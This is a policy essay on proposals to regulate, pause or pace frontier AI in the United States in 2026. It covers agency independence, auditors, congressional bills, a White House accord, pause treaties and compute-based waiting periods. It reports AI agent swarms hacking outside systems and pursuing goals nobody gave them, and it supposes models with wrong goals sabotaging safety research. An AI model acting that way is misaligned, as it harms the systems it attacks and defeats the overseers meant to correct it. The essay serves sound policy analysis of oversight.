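For most of the past century, Congress protected some regulators from politics by forbidding the president to fire their leaders without good cause. The Supreme Court removed that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. Every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, as the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026).

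The ruling weakens the case for an expert agency modelled on the FAA. Even if its staff understood a model well, a president could dismiss its head for blocking a release by a company he favoured. He could also use the agency against a company he disliked. This worry is realistic, given that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman".

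Thomas uses this to argue for a self-regulatory organisation. Its board would belong to a private non-profit, so the president could not remove the members. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could dismiss them.

The Constitution limits how independent the private body can be. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, its rules cannot bind anyone until a government agency approves them, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. A president who could not dismiss the board could therefore still tell the agency to reject its rules or budget. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons, consult the public on its demands for new rules and face review in court. These safeguards would slow political interference and make it visible, but a determined administration could still leave the body with outdated rules.

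Thomas's design also weakens democratic control, because voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but have no control over a private board. The ruling therefore leaves Congress with an awkward choice between a regulator close to the president and one closer to the industry.

### Gadinis's alternative: standards and auditors

Gadinis would avoid both by starting from what companies already do. He argues that governance can begin before a government acts. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Major developers publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. Gadinis says the EU copied this system almost intact in its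 AI Act.

Gadinis argues that companies cannot, by themselves, give outsiders a reason to believe them. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to check its chief executive but failed when it tried. Gadinis therefore wants frontier developers to follow a written standard, and independent auditors to verify that each company does. He notes that California has begun to register AI auditors, although there is no standard for them to audit against.

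Gadinis takes accounting as his precedent. In 1973 professional bodies founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had to give up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

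This history supports the case for government power more than Gadinis's title suggests. The club reformed because a regulator that controlled access to American investors refused to accept its work. The change took 28 years. Independent standards have not always made auditors independent, either. The United States had its own accounting standards board when Enron's auditor, which Enron paid, approved the misleading accounts that came to light in 2001.

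Gadinis also exaggerates how closely the AI Act follows the companies' own system. No company had given an outsider anything like the Commission's power to order a model withdrawn. Still, his proposal would improve most of the others, because a federal agency, a self-regulatory organisation or a court would judge developers better with a written standard and facts that auditors had checked.

### Rival plans and who could stop a model

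Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's version of the FINRA plan. According to Claims Journal, it would create an independent regulator that reports to the SEC, and would give Wall Street and AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. Gadinis instead says the regulator would report to a Treasury official. In July, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and nobody had publicly explained how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would use. The administration later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to a headline in The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

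An executive order could only have been a first step. Thomas argues that only a statute can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until Congress passes one, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, protect them from antitrust claims, and have the government buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards.

The Senate's draft would give the government more direct power. John Thune, the majority leader, negotiated it with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge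 those decisions in federal court. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the evidence came only from a developer, officials could seldom defend in court a decision to block a model. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak federal system could replace duties that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted.

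Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. Its name stands partly for oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53, and counts operations from later substantial modifications as well as the original training.

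A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the July version would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". The post also notes that the responsible official could raise the threshold but not lower it. This is a serious flaw because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold, and only a new act of Congress could lower it.

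A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power could apply to a model already in use, unlike a review before release.

A new expert agency is the most ambitious option. Amodei wants one that could block releases from its first day. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and pause development until a new cabinet agency is in place. Thomas thinks a new independent agency would inherit the least from existing institutions but would be the hardest to get through Congress, and could take years to set up. He adds that Congress has never given a direct regulator all the advantages of a self-regulatory organisation. It has given some of them to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by their fees and sets its own pay scale.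 A well-designed AI agency could have the same arrangements, even if it could not pay salaries of $1 million.

| Proposal | Who would hold the expertise | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 voluntary framework | Federal testers | Nobody |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's staff, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Thomas's version | The body's staff, with a supervisor built from CAISI | The body before deployment, the supervisor afterwards |
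| Treasury plan | A body reporting to the SEC, with advice from industry | Not settled in July |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The government, subject to the courts |
| Amodei's agency | Government testers or private ones it authorises | The agency, from the first day |
| Gadinis's standards board | Independent standard-setters and auditors | Nobody directly |

Altman's plan, which does not fit easily into the table, would have the United States lead an international forum that certifies countries and companies. Those that comply would get access to frontier models and markets. Axios compares the plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

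All of these plans face the objection that American rules would help China. After the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. A review of up to 30 days would slow developers down, but they could run their own final tests during the same month. The open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a one-month delay would not have erased that lead, though an open-ended review might.

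Critics also fear that complex rules would entrench the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to comply. Exempting less capable models would help most startups, but a startup about to overtake the leaders would still have to pass tests that those leaders had helped to write.

Foreign models are harder to control under any of the plans. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not passed the tests, and would keep a public register of approved open-weight models. He accepts that determined individuals would still obtain unapproved models, but expects the rules to cover most businesses, which account for most use.

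### The White House accord

With the order and the Senate talks stalled, the administration settled for promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The name uses the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that the monitoring works and that people fix the problems it finds. The other two layers are an outside audit and a board committee, which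 should also make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

This addresses the right weakness. An internal team whose job was to follow up alerts might have told OpenAI's leaders about the agents' message board in June. A committee of directors would matter more when executives are the obstacle. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

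The accord does not define adequate monitoring, so each auditor will have to judge a company largely against the company's own rules. Gadinis had pointed out this gap 12 days earlier. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Trump had written that month that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

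### December 2026

Congress had passed none of the bills by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that legislators lacked a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled. According to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said the committee could consider a bill only in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

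The election changed the prospects for a federal AI regulator more than the talks did. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and argue that AI's rapid growth demands action. In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)). Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal regulator with power over AI releases therefore probably needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

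But Congress can investigate without his signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight in the coming year. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), it advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. California's deception claim against OpenAI also suggests that a promise such as the accord may have legal consequences even though it creates no legal duty.

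## Proposals to stop development, from the 2023 letter to the Sanders bill

Most of the federal plans would let developers keep building more capable models while the government learns to oversee them. Some people argue that nobody should build the next model until companies or regulators can tell whether it will be safe.

The best-known proposal to stop AI development is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In the autumn of 2025 the institute followed it with a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at nearly every mental task. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have long argued that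 superintelligence could kill everyone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress.

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | Draft treaty | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training runs above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Superintelligence, for good; work on models trained with 10^25 operations or more, for a time |
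| For whom | All AI labs | Everyone | All countries, led by the United States and China | Anyone in the United States |
| For how long | At least six months | Until two conditions hold | Possibly decades | Until a new federal department is ready |
| Who checks | Not specified | Not specified | An international body, with both governments also checking for themselves | The new department |
| What ends it | The six months pass | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not settled, but probably years of success in safety research | The department has all its staff and has set clear rules |

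### The 2023 letter and its aftermath

The letter appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. Work on smaller systems and the use of existing models would continue. The labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules to ensure that any system that followed them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

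OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their computing power grew. The signatories responded, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the computing power of a training run to decide which models were "more powerful than GPT-4". It also cited the precedent of biologists who halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and, at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, agreed on rules for resuming them safely. Those biologists had far less money at stake than AI developers do.

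The letter now has more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading developer stopped and no government made one stop. Elon Musk signed it and launched a new developer, xAI, a few months later. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. The institute had hoped that a public commitment by all the labs at once would relieve this pressure.

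The letter's requests to governments fared better. They included new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A companion brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, made policy recommendations in April 2023. By 2026 the European Union and Britain had specialist AI bodies, and the EU and California had laws covering AI models trained with computing power above a set threshold, though nobody can show how much of this the letter caused.

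Some developers also promised to pause under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and similar commitments by Meta and OpenAI from 2025. The senator's office complains that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had slowed its training two weeks earlier. But each company still decides when its own condition applies.

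### From a pause to a treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the letter. It replaces the letter's fixed six-month term with two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, so it avoids the question of what happens if the time runs out without anyone learning anything. It doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree, or whether an opinion poll could show public support or a vote would be necessary. A single sentence can attract very different people partly because it leaves such questions open.

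Scher and colleagues drafted detailed rules under which nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques from an approved list. People could keep using older models, but could not train any of them further with more than 10^23 operations.

These limits are low. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Two models that anyone could download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times as much training compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues prefer to be cautious because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model.

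The treaty relies mainly on controlling chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and require any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. Someone could cheat with a cluster that small, but at full speed it performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so it would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

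Better algorithms would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a model that would now take 10^24 operations would take a twenty-seventh as many, and the same 16 chips could train it in under a month. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave about two years' worth of improvement. The draft therefore restricts research on more capable general models as well as training, while allowing specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

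The United States and China would form an executive council, which could make new decisions only if both agreed. Beneath it, a technical body would propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its head could change them immediately, much faster than any legislature could, and the change would last 30 days. The authors suggest lifting the restrictions when researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency.

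### The Sanders bill

The bill before Congress combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar's short summary of their plans, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

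The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

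Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Casar now also talks about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

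The pause would end when the department is ready, a test that is much easier to judge than whether AI is safe, but also easy to manipulate. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund staff. A president who wanted development to resume could appoint a secretary who filled the posts quickly and issued weak rules. The pause would also begin before the department existed, so at first the department could not do its job of monitoring developers.

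### What a pause can buy

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) offers a useful way to judge these proposals. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities that society needs in order to develop advanced AI safely: developing each new level of capability safely ("safety progress"), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a development would be ("risk evaluation"), and holding development back when safety requires it ("capability restraint").

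A pause provides capability restraint but not the other two, though it gives people time to work on them. At Davis-Besse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to shut down the reactor but didn't use it because it had misjudged the risk.

Carlsmith's central argument is that safety work takes time, and will fail if there is too little time for it before each new stage of AI. AI models may do much of this research themselves, but they will need time too. If someone admits that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still rejects any slowdown, Carlsmith says their plan for that case is "to die". He thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", so that governments can stop if the evidence gets worse, but he does not conclude that they should stop everything now.

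People disagree about whether researchers could make good use of a pause. Some dangers may appear only in models that nobody has built yet, and a pause would delay the chance to study them. But even without a more capable model, researchers could spend many months explaining the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents METR has documented.

Building a regulator would take longer than six months. Even Britain's well-funded AI institute needed about two years to reach 100 technical staff. If a new American department hired at that pace, the pause in the Sanders bill could last two years or more.

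A pause could also give governments time to negotiate, but its effect on the talks is hard to predict. If the United States stopped first, it would show that it was serious, and it could open its data centres to inspection. But it would also give up something for which China might have made concessions. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that both countries stop together.

### What would continue during a pause

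A halt to training would not remove the models that people already use. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had already trained, so an order in early July to stop new training runs would not have prevented it. Existing models can also become more useful during a pause if companies connect them to new tools or, as Britain's institute found, let them use more computing power on each task.

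Scher and colleagues want to stop early because once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require far more intrusive inspections. They give the same warning about models that can automate much of AI research. That problem has become more pressing in the year since. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. During a pause that covered only training, those models could keep looking for better algorithms.

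Developers outside the agreement would also continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

A pause only postpones the need for technical understanding, because someone eventually has to decide whether to resume development, and no agreed test for that decision exists yet. Officials can enforce a limit on computing power without knowing what a model can do, but they need to know that to lift the limit responsibly. Carlsmith calls a halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting", and thinks green-lighting would be much harder to organise between countries. Inspectors from several countries would have to judge the next model, perhaps without learning the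 algorithms that made it valuable.

### How far developers could catch up

During a halt to large training runs, developers could still buy chips and improve their algorithms. Suppose the computing power available for the largest run grows fourfold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains would make training 12 times as effective after a year. The first run after a six-month pause could therefore be about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) as effective as the last one before it.

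Without a pause, training would have reached the same level by then, but probably in smaller steps, with a chance to test the models along the way. Carlsmith lists such a build-up, or "overhang", among the ways restraint could do harm. The table shows how large the jump could be if governments also froze the chip supply, research, or both.

| What stops | Jump after six months | Jump after two years |
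|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3.5 times | 144 times |
| Training runs and growth in chips | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Training runs and research on algorithms | 2 times | 16 times |
| All three | None | None |

The letter belongs in the first row. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), drafted in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Together with a pause in training, it would move the United States towards the second row, although American developers might still use data centres abroad. Only the draft treaty aims for the last row. Even under that treaty, a small amount of continued research would matter over decades, since research at a tenth of its normal pace would still triple efficiency in ten years.

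These results depend on the assumed rates. The fourfold growth in computing power is only illustrative, and the threefold gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that is probably out of date. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests a higher figure. It covers only task performance at one company, but if algorithms everywhere are also improving twice as fast, each year now brings two years of progress, and efficiency would grow ninefold a year. The jump after six months would then be sixfold instead of 3.5-fold, and freezing the supply of chips would reduce it only to threefold.

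Developers might not catch up completely after a pause. Engineers learn from large runs, and an algorithm that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Companies might also order fewer chips if they did not know when they could use them. But a pause would also free chips reserved for training, which developers could use to run AI models that do research. A six-month pause on training alone is therefore of doubtful value unless people use it to prepare for a large step forward when it ends.

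### Can a law define what it bans?

Critics of the Sanders bill say it would outlaw models that people already use. The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The characteristics include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers and deceive people. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research and hack, so by their own account the bill would ban the leading models now.

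This criticism is persuasive against the list of traits, and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. It is much weaker against the pause itself, which depends on a set number of operations. Scher and colleagues avoid arguments about what a model might become by treating any unauthorised training above their limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The bill's supporters could similarly drop the traits, or define them by agreed tests once such tests exist.

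The list could also damage safety culture. Under the bill, an engineer who reported that a model could deceive people might be reporting a crime, and according to Reason the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A company might therefore prefer not to look for such abilities. At Davis-Besse, staff kept quiet about faults just to avoid the work of fixing them. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so they presumably expect companies to report them. The law would work better if it protected developers that promptly did so.

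### Could anyone enforce it?

A developer could secretly continue during a halt, but large training runs would be the hardest work to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. An inspector who counts chips needs much less expertise, and much less trust in the company's staff, than one who has to judge a safety case.

Carlsmith considers AI research much harder to monitor than chips, and points out that as algorithms improve, any chips that escape control become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check approved training runs for new techniques. This would catch some violations, but it relies on researchers being willing to report their colleagues and, in some countries, their own government. Scher and colleagues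 say it is hard to predict how well their measures would work.

Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments new powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument convinces only people who think superintelligence is close. Carlsmith, who takes the danger from AI seriously, still worries most about international restraint that concentrates power.

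### China

The most common objection in Washington is that China would keep developing advanced AI. In a statement on the Sanders bill, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, said the ban would give Beijing "a strategic advantage" without removing the underlying risks. It also warned that Americans would lose medical and economic benefits over largely speculative dangers. President Trump made a similar argument about competition at the United Nations that month, saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

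In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is no longer a safe assumption if the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated. The British tests of open-weight models suggest a similarly small gap. A pause that lasted until a new department had hired its staff would probably use up the whole lead.

Supporters can answer that being ahead is no protection if nobody can control what the winner builds. Casar responded to the demand for an international agreement first by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address China. The bill directs the government to seek a worldwide ban, but American developers would have to stop before anyone else had agreed to.

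The objection is therefore strong against an open-ended American pause and much weaker against the draft treaty, under which China would stop too. But the treaty's council can act only if both countries agree, so either could probably block a decision to resume, even if scientists thought resuming was safe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, would start with an enforceable deal between the two countries. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" than their ban.

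### Would a pause protect today's leaders?

A pause could also preserve the advantage of the companies that are ahead when it begins. They would keep earning money from their existing models, while newcomers could not train better ones.

How much a limit favors the leading companies depends on where it is set. The 2023 letter would have stopped only the few developers able to go beyond GPT-4 and left everyone else free to approach that level, so it would have helped smaller companies catch up. The draft treaty would do more to protect the leaders, because they could keep models they had already trained above the limit, while a new company could not legally use as much computing power to match them. Under the Sanders bill the advantage might come later, because a large company can more easily afford the lawyers and safety staff needed to win a charter.

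Governments could reduce the advantage by requiring the leading companies to offer their existing models to other companies on fair terms. That would add the economic regulation that Wheeler wants alongside safety rules, and it would need officials who understand both the market and the technology.

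## Proposals to slow development: waiting periods, compute caps and safety thresholds

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Developers would keep training models and serving customers, but each advance would take longer, leaving more time for safety work. The idea appeals to people who reject a pause, including the heads of several companies that would have to slow down, but it is vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless that changed.

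### From an employees' letter to an outline for a law

In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down, which made it easy to sign.

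On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

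He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believed there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His three-step plan was to place evaluators inside every frontier developer, set common limits for companies in democratic countries, and coordinate with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed.

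On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or outsiders it licensed, would test the models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
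- A new model would have to wait before it could help to improve later ones.
- Developers could not train or deploy models whose capabilities had outrun their safety and security.

According to passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, states could go further in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm. Dario Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first.

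Anthropic also took steps of its own, summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It started moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

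Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to impose. Häggström (2026), who wants developers to stop altogether, says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he can hardly find words for how inadequate it is. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a real sacrifice. A law would impose the delay on all of them, if a regulator could enforce it.

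### Waiting periods

A developer that finishes a better model can use it to help develop the next one the same day. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The developer could use the model for other purposes in the meantime.

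A waiting period slows research and also gives testers time to find faults in a model before it influences its successor. Without that time, a model that had learned the wrong goals might sabotage safety research or pass those goals on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policies for it, make this point in *How to pace the US frontier*. They are discussing a longer waiting period, under which developers could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

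*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how enforcement of a waiting period might work. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only one exact set of model weights. The waiting period would start when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended the developer's staff could use that version only for safety testing. The required wait could be 10 days at first and later rise to 90. The auditor could let the developer use a named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a model already causing damage.

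The fingerprint makes the date easy to check. A regulator would also have to decide whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, which is harder. Developers could try to avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none of them significant on its own. The hash proposal deals with this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger a new wait. But someone still has to choose the tests and decide how large a gain is significant.

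The hardest thing to check is how staff use a new model during the wait. An engineer might ask it to repair software that both safety and capability researchers rely on. A dishonest company could also run forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about dates requires audited records of how a developer uses its computing power.

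According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the developer releases the model to the public. Patel reasons that a model too risky to sell is certainly too risky to use for building its successor. The rule would discourage developers from keeping their best models secret while using them for research. It would also give them a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, which is the opposite of what Anthropic is now trying to do.

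### Caps on computing power for research

A compute cap limits how much of a developer's computing power can go into making models more capable. The developer could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a developer that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for customers. Under a cap, capability research might fall to about 20 per cent and customers' share rise to 51 per cent.

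The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware, for how long and with which data. Software and staff would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen doubt that the basic method could work against a company determined to cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

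A regulator would therefore need a full inventory of a developer's chips, including rented ones, and a way to compare chips of different speeds. This is mostly accounting, but sorting computing jobs into safety and capability research takes more expertise, because an experiment that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes could make it both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would err on the side of counting too much work as capability research, since missing some of it would defeat the cap. The system would also depend on the company's safety culture, because researchers under a tight cap would be tempted to describe their experiments as safety work and could do so without lying outright.

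Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid some of these judgements. The government could require a developer to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for private research. The developer would have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. An auditor would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from a discovery it had to share with its rivals.

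A cap that limits research to a percentage of a developer's computing power would loosen as that power grows. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assumes that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year. At that rate, a developer that had to cut research from 64 to 15 per cent of its computing power would have as much for research as before the cut in about 17 months. A limit fixed at a share of the computing power in use on a set date would not loosen in this way. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the example of 10 per cent of what companies use at the end of 2026.

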